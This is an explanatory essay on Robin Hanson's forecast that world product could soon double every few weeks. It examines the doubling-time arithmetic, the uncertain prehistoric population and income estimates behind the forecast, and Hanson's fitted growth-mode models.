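# Forecasting a faster economy from past jumps in growth

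## The claim and the arithmetic of doubling

World product, also called gross world product, is the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services that people produce in the world in a year. For most of history it grew so slowly that it barely changed in a lifetime. By rough estimates, the economy took about 250,000 years to double when people lived by hunting and gathering and about 900 years when they lived by farming, and the doubling time has fallen to a couple of decades since the Industrial Revolution. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, reads this record as a series of distinct regimes, with a jump in the growth rate between one and the next. Since the late 1990s he has asked what another jump of similar size would bring, and his answer is that the world economy would double every few weeks.

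According to *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, each past change of regime made growth between 60 and 250 times as fast. If the next one follows the same pattern, the article estimates, the world economy would go from doubling "in 15 years or so" to doubling in "somewhere from a week to a month".

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to double at its current growth rate. A growth mode, such as foraging, farming or industry, is a long period in which world product grows at a roughly constant rate. A transition is the period in which a faster mode replaces a slower one. The speed-up factor of a transition is the old mode's doubling time divided by the new mode's.

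Hanson gets both of his speed-up factors by comparing doubling times. In roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million. That four-hundredfold increase is 8.6 doublings, so one doubling took some 230,000 years on average. (He counts people here because hunters lived close to subsistence, so greater output mostly meant more people.) Farmers then doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. Industry doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming. These two factors are the ends of his range of 60 to 250.

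Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks, a slower range than the article's week to a month. The article's range fits a starting point of about six years, which is the doubling time that industry is still slowly approaching, according to Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, in circulation by 2004.

Hanson also compares modes by their length, measured as the number of times world product doubles while the mode lasts. Hunting lasted about two million years and industry has lasted a few centuries so far, but their lengths in doublings are similar. IEEE Spectrum gives nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten to date for industry.

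### How firmly Hanson holds it

The projection is largely Hanson's work. David Roodman, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, credits him as the first to study economic output, rather than population, over roughly a million years. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to examine whether an even faster growth mode might follow the present one.

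Hanson's forecast of the economy's next doubling time has changed over the years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list in June 1998, Hanson (1998) predicted a doubling time "between one month and four years", to arrive within the next 50 years or so. The May 2000 revision of the paper he was then working on, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), gave a doubling time "perhaps as short as two weeks", to arrive within the next century. A later blog post, *The Great Cycle Rule*, put it at about a month.

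Hanson's wording has mostly been cautious. The paper's conclusion depends on taking seriously the model of history as a series of growth modes, and on the next transition resembling the old ones. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson (2000) wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days. In the blog post, he calls his figures "only very rough guesses". The 2008 article is less cautious and opens with Hanson saying that he expects a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He explained on his blog that this was put "a bit too boldly", and that his last draft had said only that such a break may come.

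He does defend looking at past patterns. Forecasters call this an outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar past events without a model of what causes the next one. He writes in IEEE Spectrum that one would be a fool to be confident that every pattern will continue, but that it also seems to him "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see".

### From a growth rate to a doubling time

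Growth rates and doubling times are two ways of stating the same thing, and the conversion takes one line. Suppose world product grows at a continuous rate *g*, so that after *t* years it equals its starting value times e^(*gt*). It has doubled when e^(*gT*) = 2, which gives

*T* = ln 2 / *g*, with ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

Statistical offices publish the growth rate from one year to the next, *r*, rather than the continuous rate, *g*. The two are related by *g* = ln(1 + *r*). For growth of 3% a year, *g* is 0.0296 and the doubling time is 23.4 years. At such low rates *g* and *r* are nearly equal, so the rule of thumb of dividing 70 by the percentage works well. The rule becomes less accurate as growth gets faster. At 30% a year it gives a doubling time of 2.3 years, when the correct figure is 2.6.

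| Growth of world product | Continuous rate per year | Doubling time | Output after one year, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 0.030 | 23.4 years | 1.03 |
| 30% a year | 0.262 | 2.6 years | 1.3 |
| Doubling every year | 0.693 | 1 year | 2 |
| Doubling every month | 8.32 | 1 month | 4,096 |
| Doubling every two weeks | 18.0 | 2 weeks | 67,108,864 |

Much of the recent literature uses the second row as a threshold and calls growth above 30% a year explosive. Hanson projects growth far faster than that. Doubling every month would give 12 doublings in a year, more than he counts in the entire foraging era, the entire farming era, or the industrial era up to 2008. Doubling every two weeks would give 26 and multiply output about 67 million times. Doubling every week, the fast end of his range, would give 52 and multiply output 4.5 quadrillion times. The doubling time measures speed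 and doesn't imply that the pace could last a full year, just as a car can travel at 100 kilometres an hour for five minutes.

The table also shows why the speed-up factor compares doubling times rather than yearly percentages. Going from a doubling every 15 years to a doubling every month is a speed-up of 180, and the continuous growth rate rises by the same factor, from 0.046 to 8.3. But the yearly percentage rises by a factor of more than 86,000, from 4.7% to 409,500%, because growth compounds within the year. Someone who took "180 times faster" to mean 180 times 4.7% would get about 850% a year, which is a doubling time of nearly four months rather than one.

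World growth today is close to the top row. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, and 3.4% for 2027, as Business Standard reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). At 3.1%, world product doubles in 22.7 years. Twelve doublings, which would take one year if output doubled monthly, would then take about 270 years.

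The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), published in June, forecasts lower growth for 2026, at 2.5%, which implies a doubling time of 28 years. Part of the gap arises because the Bank weights countries at market exchange rates in its headline number, while the Fund weights them at purchasing power parity. Purchasing power parity corrects for differences in price levels and so gives more weight to emerging and developing economies, where growth is faster. The Bank's forecast for 2026 rises to 2.9% with those weights, a doubling time of 24 years. The two institutions then agree on 3.5% for 2025, a doubling time of 20 years.

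So the present doubling time is between 20 and 28 years, depending on the year and the weights. Hanson's "15 years or so" corresponds to growth of 4.7% a year, a higher rate than any of these doubling times implies.

### Three shapes of growth

A doubling time describes the speed of growth at one moment. The projection also depends on how the doubling time changes, and here people easily confuse three kinds of curve because all of them rise steeply on an ordinary graph. The table below gives the year in which output reaches each level under each kind. All three start at 1 in year 0 and take 100 years to double for the first time.

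| Output | Exponential growth | Sequence of exponential modes | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| 8 | 300 | 300 | 175 |
| 16 | 400 | 310 | 187.5 |
| 32 | 500 | 320 | 193.75 |
| 64 | 600 | 330 | 196.9 |

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, here about 0.7% a year, so the doubling time is also constant. Output gains one unit in the first century and 32 in the sixth, even though the rate is the same. On a graph with a logarithmic scale, where every doubling has the same height, the curve is a straight line. Economists usually model growth this way, and the conversion rule above assumes it.

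In the sequence of exponential modes, the first mode lasts three doublings of a century each, and then the doubling time drops to ten years, a speed-up factor of 10. Growth is exponential within each mode, at 0.7% a year in the first and 7.2% in the second, and speeds up only in the transition between them. On the logarithmic graph this is a straight line with a sudden bend, which is a simplification. Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum that the transition to farming took a few millennia and the transition to industry a few centuries, though each took much less time than a single doubling in the previous mode.

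In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the quantity, so each doubling is quicker than the last and there are no separate modes. The column in the table follows the formula 200 / (200 − *t*), so its continuous growth rate is always output divided by 200, which is 0.5% a year when output is 1, 1% when it is 2, and 4% when it is 8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the doubling times of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on add up to 200 years, so the curve reaches infinity in year 200. No real quantity can do that, so the formula must fail before then. Researchers first fitted such curves to world population in 1960 and got an infinite number of people in the early twenty-first century. Hanson notes that this result soon became an infamous warning against taking a model too literally.

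Growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the doublings shorten fast enough, however. If the first takes 100 years, the second 50, the third 33, the fourth 25, and the *n*th 100/*n*, growth accelerates for ever, but the total time also increases without limit. Ten doublings take 293 years, twenty take 360, and there is no date by which all of them are over. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers this class of growth, faster than exponential but with no vertical asymptote, important and neglected.

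How much warning anyone could have had depends on the shape of the growth. The first two columns of dates are identical up to year 300, so a statistician living in that year, even with a perfect record of past output, could not tell from the growth rate whether a bend was coming. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* quotes Hanson making the same point about real history, where he writes that new and faster modes "appeared with little warning". With hyperbolic growth, the statistician would have had warning all along from the shrinking doubling times.

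A forecaster who uses a finite number of exponential modes also has to claim less than one who uses a hyperbolic curve, because output stays finite at every date, whereas the hyperbolic curve, taken literally, reaches infinite output on a particular date. Hanson relies on this difference in his paper. He grants that an endless series of faster and faster modes, with infinite world product in finite time, seems quite unreasonable, and asks only whether a world that has already changed modes several times might do so once more.

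The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists the real economy's doubling times from the year 0 onwards, in rounded figures: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. The last of these doublings ended in 1995, and the next took more than 20 years. One can read the list as a long acceleration that stalled around 1975, or as a slow mode that gave way over a few centuries to a fast one. Both readings depend heavily on the early entries, which are reconstructions based on estimates that the economic historian Brad DeLong pieced together for centuries in which no country kept regular national accounts.

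## How output before modern statistics is estimated

Economists estimate world product in the distant past by multiplying estimates of population and income per person. Brad De Long used this method in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (1998), the source of the series that Hanson uses. He took his population figures from the economist Michael Kremer, who had compiled them from older works, and incomes from 1820 onwards from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For incomes before 1820, he used a rule of his own.

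### Counting people

For the years 10,000 BC to 1900, Kremer relied on a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones that estimates the population of each part of the world. Authors in this field guess where they can't draw on ancient censuses, such as those of China and Rome, or on how many people a given kind of farming can feed. McEvedy and Jones admitted that they occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky. Newberry (2023) notes in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* that McEvedy and Jones based their estimate for the time before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today.

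Other published estimates rarely differ from theirs by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because most authors copy and adjust earlier figures. De Long remarks that it doesn't mean the estimates are correct, "just that they are the same". In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph.

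For still earlier dates, Kremer and De Long used three figures that Edward Deevey published in Scientific American in 1960: 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BC, 1 million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. Deevey got the middle figure by assuming 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres. Hanson called the three figures "forty year old speculations" and replaced them with two newer estimates. He used 10,000 people in 2 million BC, from a study of genetic evidence by the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues, and 500,000 in 750,000 BC, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss.

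*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) suggests that the newer figures may be no better. Genes carry information about the breeding population from which people today descend, but many others may have been alive at the time. Weiss's figure also seems to contain an arithmetic error. He assumed 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, which gives 9.65 million people rather than half a million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss quickly assumed that his own paper had an error.

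The half-million figure for 750,000 BC matters because it makes growth during the foraging era look steady. On Hanson's numbers, population doubled at a nearly constant rate, every 221,000 years up to 750,000 BC and every 247,000 years from then until 10,000 BC, when it reached 4 million. If the figure should be 9.65 million, population doubled every 126,000 years until 750,000 BC and then fell by more than half by 10,000 BC. The mistake may be in the density instead, in which case half a million could still be right. Deevey's figures give a third history, in which the doubling time shrinks from 233,000 years to 158,000 and then to 58,000. So whether foraging was a single mode with a constant growth rate depends on which guesses one uses.

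The genetic study helps little with the choice, because it found only that the data "cannot reject exponential growth" between 2 million BC and 10,000 BC, which is much weaker than finding evidence for it. In *Study puts 'Eve theory' of human evolution to rest*, a University of Michigan account in The University Record, Hawks says that the data rule out a later collapse to a small population, but that many details of the ice ages remain unclear.

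Of Hanson's 54 data points, only his two replacements are from before 10,000 BC. De Long's table has 19 points for the years 1800 to 2000.

### From people to incomes

De Long bases his rule for incomes on a pattern in Maddison's figures. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars.

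De Long explains the pattern in the manner of Thomas Malthus, who argued that people multiply until they have barely enough to live on. If that is right, the growth rate of a population shows how far its income is above subsistence, and the relationship also works backwards. His table implies that a population that isn't growing has an income of about $340 per person, so the rule is roughly

income per person = $340 + $1,165 × (population growth in % a year).

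In Kremer's figures, for example, population grew by 0.19% a year in the century before 1500, by 0.25% a year in the century after, and not at all between 1600 and 1650. De Long averages these three periods to smooth the series, which gives 0.15% for 1500. The rule then adds $172 to the $340, giving $512.

De Long acknowledges that he infers early incomes rather than measuring them. In Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of *Estimates of World GDP*, he adds that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air", by reasoning from slow population growth to low income. He also checks the conclusion that people were poor against evidence from skeletons. Men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 inches both today and before farming, which suggests that farmers ate badly.

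The evidence for general poverty is better than the evidence for the rule. Roodman objects that De Long takes a relationship from a period when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions and applies it to a period when those conditions prevailed. The rule's results also poorly match the estimates for earlier centuries that Maddison later published. Maddison estimates that average income fell slightly from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. De Long estimates that it rose from $404 to $494 in the first period and barely grew in the second.

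Roodman therefore drops De Long's rule and uses Maddison's estimates from the year 1 onwards. For 10,000 BC and earlier he assumes $400 per person a year, Maddison's figure for subsistence. The series he studied most in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) starts in 10,000 BC with a world product of $1.6 billion, which is four million people times $400. De Long's rule gives $344 per person and $1.38 billion for the same date.

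The table shows De Long's "preferred" series, which adjusts for new kinds of goods, alongside his series without that adjustment. All amounts are in 1990 dollars.

| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person, unadjusted | World product, unadjusted (billions) | World product, preferred (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | $340 | $0.04 | $0.01 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | $344 | $1.38 | $0.37 |
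| 1 | 170 | $404 | $69 | $18.5 |
| 1500 | 425 | $512 | $218 | $59 |
| 1800 | 900 | $722 | $650 | $175 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | $1,263 | $2,052 | $1,103 |
| 1950 | 2,516 | $2,138 | $5,379 | $4,082 |
| 2000 | 6,272 | $6,103 | $38,282 | $41,017 |

In the table, population grows 3,400-fold between 1,000,000 BC and 1500, while income per person grows by half. Nearly all the growth in estimated output before 1500 therefore comes from population growth, and any error in the population figures produces a proportional error in world product.

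Newer series still rely on the same sources. In a review, Newberry prefers HYDE 3.2, a 2017 database, for population since 5000 BC, but finds it essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones apart from better recent data and some regional supplements. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025) gives output in 2021 prices back to the year 1. It uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards and extends them backwards with growth rates from the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, and before 1820 with Maddison's own. Using 2021 prices changes the size of the numbers but adds no information about how fast the ancient economy grew.

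### New goods and the 15-year doubling time

The adjustment in De Long's preferred series greatly raises its estimate of modern growth. Standard statistics value past output at recent prices, which doesn't account for how few kinds of goods people could choose from. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1997 that these statistics therefore greatly understate growth since 1800. De Long agrees, and writes that he would be extremely unhappy if he could spend his income only on kinds of goods that existed before 1800.

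He estimates that about three-quarters of world spending goes to kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. In some models of growth, true output is proportional to purchasing power times the number of kinds of goods. If the kinds that existed in 1800 now account for only a quarter of spending, the number of kinds has grown fourfold, so he multiplies the growth in income since 1800 by four. He in effect calls this choice "somewhat arbitrary", and he also publishes the unadjusted series for readers who dislike the adjustment.

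Hanson uses De Long's preferred series, which De Long had adjusted upwards. In this series, world product doubled every 25 years on average between 1800 and 2000, compared with every 34 years without the adjustment. Between 1950 and 2000 it doubled every 15.0 years, compared with every 17.7 without the adjustment. Hanson's doubling time of "15 years or so" therefore matches a half-century of unusually fast growth in the adjusted series, which helps explain why it is shorter than the 20 to 28 years that official figures for 2025 and 2026 imply.

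The adjustment divides all the figures before 1800 by the same number, so it leaves growth in that period unchanged and makes the industrial era look faster relative to the farming era. Roodman notes that the quality and variety of goods also improved in many places between 800 and 1800. Since he cannot measure those gains, he makes no adjustment in either period. Newberry also considers De Long's unadjusted series more accurate. Unadjusted figures are safer for comparing growth rates before and after 1800, even if De Long is right that the standard figures miss something important.

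### Archaeological evidence on steady growth

Archaeologists can study ancient population growth without any of these estimates by using radiocarbon dating, which gives the age of charcoal, bones and nutshells. If more people leave more remains, the number of dated finds from each period is a rough index of how many people lived then. The index is rough because some remains decay and because people with different ways of life leave different amounts behind.

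Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used this method and found that populations worldwide grew by about 0.04% a year for most of the last 12,000 years. Early farming societies in Europe grew no faster than North American foraging societies of the same period. Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, stresses how long the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado sustained this growth rate, from 13,000 to 6,000 years ago.

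Growth of 0.04% a year means a doubling about every 1,700 years. That is about half the speed of Hanson's farming mode, but more than 130 times the speed of his foraging mode. The forager population can't have grown this fast for most of its history, since 10,000 people would have become 4 million in 15,000 years. Either it grew in bursts separated by long standstills or crashes, or something changed when the last ice age ended.

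Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, would expect populations to grow in bursts and then crash. Anthropologists who counted recent foragers found growth of 1.6% a year among the Hadza of East Africa and 2% among the Ache of South America. At 1% to 3% a year, a hundred foragers would become billions in under 2,000 years. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Norway and Finland, from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, suggest why this never happened. The Sámi population grew by 1% to 3% a year for a time and then crashed, sometimes because of war and sometimes probably because game ran short.

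Tallavaara and Jørgensen then tested whether radiocarbon dates could reveal such swings. They simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 artificial dates from it, and added the errors that real dating involves. The resulting curve showed only the average trend. They conclude that archaeological growth rates measure slow changes in the average size of a population, which depends on how much food the environment yields. In their view, forager populations can grow over the long term only if their environment becomes more productive.

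Hanson allows for disasters that interrupt an otherwise smooth growth in capacity, so crashes alone don't contradict his account. Dependence on the environment is harder to reconcile with it. If climate set the average number of foragers, the doubling time of 230,000 years is just an average over irregular changes, and there may have been no steady process for farming to speed up.

Other radiocarbon studies, unlike that of Zahid and colleagues, find a jump in growth when farming arrives. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (2014) found major population growth, which the age structure of cemeteries confirmed, followed by collapses across the continent. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) found that population in the central Mediterranean rose markedly with the first farms about 8,100 years ago and peaked 600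 years later. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021) dates the change in growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu to about a century after the earliest signs of rice farming.

In eastern North America, the order was reversed, and population grew before people domesticated plants. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) reports that population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and grew rapidly until 5,200 years ago, while people domesticated plants there only about 5,000 years ago.

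These results conflict less than they seem to. A boom followed by a collapse can average out to the same slow growth as foraging. And because farming reached different regions at different times, sudden local jumps can add up to a gradual rise in the world total. But the results don't show farming populations growing at one constant rate, as a literal reading of the farming mode requires.

The size of the jump is also uncertain. Newberry cites a genetic study that found that population grew five times faster with farming, far below Hanson's factor of about 250. But the study compares farmers with foragers whose populations were growing, while Hanson compares them with the average for the entire foraging era, including any periods without growth.

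Hanson thinks that archaeology supports his growth model. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he challenges the view that human behaviour underwent a revolution about 50,000 years ago. His model implies that there was no separate revolution then, and that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago, much as growth sped up between 1600 and 1900.

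As support, he quotes a news report on discoveries that supposedly modern behaviour began earlier than previously thought. Hunters in South Africa were making stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had believed, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained many objects typical of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago. But although they show when people had acquired certain skills, they don't show how fast the population or the economy grew, and a continuous acceleration would also predict gradual change. Hanson calls the data on these early periods "pretty poor".

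### How much the errors matter

HYDE puts the uncertainty in its population figures at 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Errors of this size matter less over a very long period, because an error of a factor of two adds or removes just one doubling. In Hanson's estimates, the forager population doubled 8.6 times. If 20,000 people were alive in 2 million BC instead of 10,000, it doubled 7.6 times, and the doubling time rises from 230,000 years to 260,000. Even Deevey's figures, which start a million years later with far more people, give an average doubling time of 198,000 years, though they reduce the number of doublings in the foraging mode from 8.6 to 5.

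Errors in the population estimates matter much more over shorter periods. In Kremer's figures, population rose from 170 million in the year 1 to 425 million in 1500, a doubling time of about 1,100 years. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, well within HYDE's margin, the doubling time was about 2,000 years. Determining whether growth sped up during the farming era therefore requires better data than estimating its average rate.

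Roodman tested how much such errors affect his own model, a hyperbolic curve with random shocks, which he fitted to output since 10,000 BC. He divided the earliest figure by 2.7 and later ones by steadily less, then fitted the curve again. The median year in which output becomes infinite moved only from 2047 to 2050. When he multiplied by the same amounts instead, it moved to 2043. This is good evidence that errors that all go in one direction have little effect on the model's forecast. It is weaker evidence about errors that raise one century's figure and lower the next, because these distort the growth rate in between.

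Roodman also prefers to leave out everything before 10,000 BC. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that its overall conclusion, that radical increases in growth are possible, doesn't seem sensitive to the population figures for that period. Hanson depends far more on those figures. Without an estimate of how fast the foraging economy grew, he can't calculate the speed-up from foraging to farming, which leaves only the speed-up from farming to industry in his record of world product.

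## How growth modes are fitted to the record

Hanson derived growth modes from his 54 data points by fitting two formulas, each made up of several exponentials. For each formula, he adjusted the sizes and growth rates of the exponentials until the combined curve passed as close as possible to the points. The first formula adds four exponentials. The second joins three in a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) combination, which has an extra parameter, the CES power, that sets how sharply a faster curve takes over from a slower one.

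Hanson revised the web version of his paper on 3 May 2000, and it gives the doubling times, dates and errors of both fits. The abstract of the December 2000 version describes the same two models and differs mainly in emphasis. In the May abstract, Hanson wrote that each mode grew "over one hundred times faster" than the one before, which he changed to "a hundred times faster" in December. The May version also has the world economy "will likely" change to a much faster mode within the next century, but the December version, as quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, has "could".

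In both fits Hanson minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of world product, so a 10% error counts the same in 5000 BC as in 1990. If he had measured errors in dollars, the late twentieth century would have outweighed everything before it. The recent past still has a large influence, because more than a third of the data points fall in the last two centuries of the two-million-year record.

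### Four exponentials added together

In the first model, world product at any date is the sum of four amounts, each of which grows at its own constant rate. A slow-growing amount can make up nearly all the total for a very long time while a faster one is still too small to notice. Hanson dates the start of each mode to the year when its amount becomes the largest.

| Mode | Doubling time | Dominant from | Speed-up factor | Mode length (doublings) |
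|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size, for comparison | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 270 | 7.5 |
| (no name) | 58 years | 1730 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 | more than 6.3 |

Hanson measures a mode's length as the number of doublings in the ratio of world product at the end of the mode to what the earlier terms alone would have produced by then.

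The first row, the growth of animal brains, isn't part of the fit. Hanson includes it because he thinks it was the process that mattered before humans spread, since an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a land animal with hands and a large enough brain. He takes the rate from fossils, in which the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years and the ratio of brain volume to the two-thirds power of body volume doubled about every 50 million. Brain size therefore doubled 2/3 × 1/70 + 1/50 = 0.0295 times per million years, or once every 34 million years. Hanson acknowledges that this is not obviously growth in world product, so the 150-fold speed-up from brains to hunting compares growth in two different things.

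The term with a doubling time of 58 years, which dominates from 1730 to 1903, is harder to explain. Hanson thinks it is in the model only because growth sped up more slowly between farming and modern industry than a sum of exponentials allows, and the extra term fills the gap. He therefore doesn't call it the age of steam, despite its dates. When he left the term out and used only three, the fit was visibly much worse.

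### The CES combination

Hanson's second model deals with slow transitions directly. If *x* is the old mode's curve and *y* is the new mode's, the CES combination is

*C* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*),

where *a* is the CES power. When *a* is 1, this is just *x* + *y*, as in the first model. As *a* increases without limit, *C* approaches the larger of the two curves, and the new mode takes over at the instant it moves ahead. Hanson handles three modes by nesting the formula. He joins hunting to farming with one power, then joins the result to industry with another.

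| Mode | Doubling time | Dominant from | Speed-up factor | Mode length (doublings) | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size, for comparison | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Both models have eight free parameters. The sum has a size and a growth rate for each of its four terms. The CES model has the same for each of its three terms, plus two powers that control how abrupt the transitions are. Hanson prefers the CES model, which in effect gives up the 58-year mode to make room for those powers.

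### What the CES power does to growth

The effect of the power is easiest to see in the growth rate of the combination. Taking logarithms gives

ln *C* = (1/*a*) ln(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*).

If *x* grows at the continuous rate *g*₁ and *y* at *g*₂, then *x*^*a* grows at *a* × *g*₁ and *y*^*a* at *a* × *g*₂. Differentiating with respect to time, the factor *a* cancels against 1/*a*, which leaves

growth rate of *C* = (1 − *w*) × *g*₁ + *w* × *g*₂, with *w* = *y*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*).

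The economy's growth rate is therefore a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the power determines how the weight *w* depends on the sizes of the curves. Suppose the new curve is a tenth as large as the old one. In a plain sum its weight is 1/11, or 9%, which is its share of output. With a power of 2.4 its weight is only 0.4%, so it hardly affects growth until it has nearly caught up. With a power of 0.094 its weight is 45%, and would still be 34% if the new curve were a thousandth the size of the old one.

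As the power approaches zero, the weight approaches one half whatever the sizes of the curves. Growth is then the plain average of the two rates at all times, the combination is proportional to the square root of *xy*, and no transition ever happens. (The May version gives *x* times *y* for this case, which would add the two rates instead of averaging them.)

The formula also shows how long a transition takes. The ratio of the new curve to the old one grows at the rate *g*₂ − *g*₁, so if the curves cross in year *t*₀,

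*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*g*₂ − *g*₁)(*t* − *t*₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and reaches 0.5 in year *t*₀. It takes 2 ln 9 / (*a*(*g*₂ − *g*₁)) years to climb from 0.1 to 0.9, where 2 ln 9 is about 4.39.

For farming, *g*₂ is ln 2 / 909, or 0.000763 a year, and the hunting rate is small enough to ignore. With a power of 2.4, the climb takes about 2,400 years. For industry, *g*₂ is ln 2 / 6.3, or 0.110 a year, and with a power of 0.094 the climb takes about 430 years. The move to industry took fewer years, but Hanson calls it the slow one because he measures transitions relative to how fast the modes grow. Measured in the new mode's doubling times, the climb takes within 2.7 for farming and 68 for industry. With a power of 1 for both, each would have taken about 6.4 doubling times, or 5,800 years for farming and 40 for industry.

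The same calculation explains why the model includes a mode that doubles every 58 years. In a sum of exponentials, any large speed-up takes about 6.4 doublings of the new mode to go from 10% to 90% complete. A direct change from farming to a mode that doubles every 15 years would therefore have taken less than a century. World product had been speeding up for longer than that, so an intermediate mode is needed to fit the record.

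### Why industry becomes dominant only in 2020

In the paper's model, industry overtakes farming in 2020, which sounds wrong. Hal Finney (2000), one of the paper's first readers, questioned the date in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a mailing-list message about a draft from that March. The draft gave the date as 2019, which he first took for a misprint. He asked whether agriculture really still produced more than industry, and he doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years when every 15 years seemed more reasonable.

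Hanson (2000) replied in the same thread that in the middle of a transition the economy grows at only half its final rate, so a doubling time of 15 years over the previous half-century is consistent with an underlying mode that doubles every 6.3 years. The weighted average supports this. The table below applies that average to the rounded parameters of the May version.

| Year | Weight on industry | Continuous growth rate per year | Doubling time |
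|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 1% | 0.2% | 310 years |
| 1700 | 4% | 0.5% | 150 years |
| 1800 | 9% | 1.1% | 62 years |
| 1900 | 23% | 2.5% | 27 years |
| 1950 | 33% | 3.7% | 19 years |
| 2000 | 45% | 5.0% | 14 years |
| 2020 | 50% | 5.5% | 12.5 years |
| 2100 | 69% | 7.7% | 9 years |

Between 1950 and 2000 the fitted curve doubles every 16 years on average, close to the 15 years in De Long's preferred series. The doubling time of 6.3 years is a limit the curve approaches over the next few centuries. No one has observed it in world product; Hanson inferred it from how growth sped up before 2000. If the fit is right, growth should still be speeding up, but official figures for 2025 and 2026 imply a doubling time of 20 to 28 years.

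The year 2020 is the midpoint of a change in the growth rate, but it is much harder to interpret as the year when one part of the economy outgrew another. When two curves are equal, their combined value is 2^(1/*a*) times either one. With the power for farming, this factor is 1.33, so hunting and farming together yield less than their sum, which is reasonable if they compete for the same land. With the power for industry, the factor is about 1,600, so when the two curves cross in 2020, each is about 1/1,600 of world product.

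The industry curve doubles every 6.3 years, so it shrinks very fast going back from 2020. In 1800, when De Long's preferred series puts world product at $175 billion, the industry curve is worth about two dollars, yet it accounts for more than nine-tenths of that year's growth in the formula. Economists often put constants in front of *x*^*a* and *y*^*a*, which would change the size of each curve without changing the fitted total. The sizes therefore have no meaning by themselves, unlike the weights and growth rates.

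### Old sectors and new ones

Hanson wants the growth modes to describe something real as well as fit the data. If they do, he writes, only a handful of the thousands of large changes in economic history were fundamental. The rest were either mostly irrelevant or bound to happen in some form at about that time.

His explanation starts with the fact that many things grow much faster than the economy for a while. Nearly all of them slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them. Very rarely, one of them changes the economy so thoroughly that total growth speeds up to match it. The economy can then be thought of as an old sector and a new one. The new sector was growing at its own fast rate long before this showed in the totals, and it keeps that rate once it dominates.

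Faster growth may not have begun earlier because it requires a minimum scale, which is the simplest explanation Hanson finds in other economists' models. A new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In another version, people in a larger economy make more attempts to discover a new mode, and so find one sooner. In either case, the transition would happen when the economy reached a roughly predetermined size.

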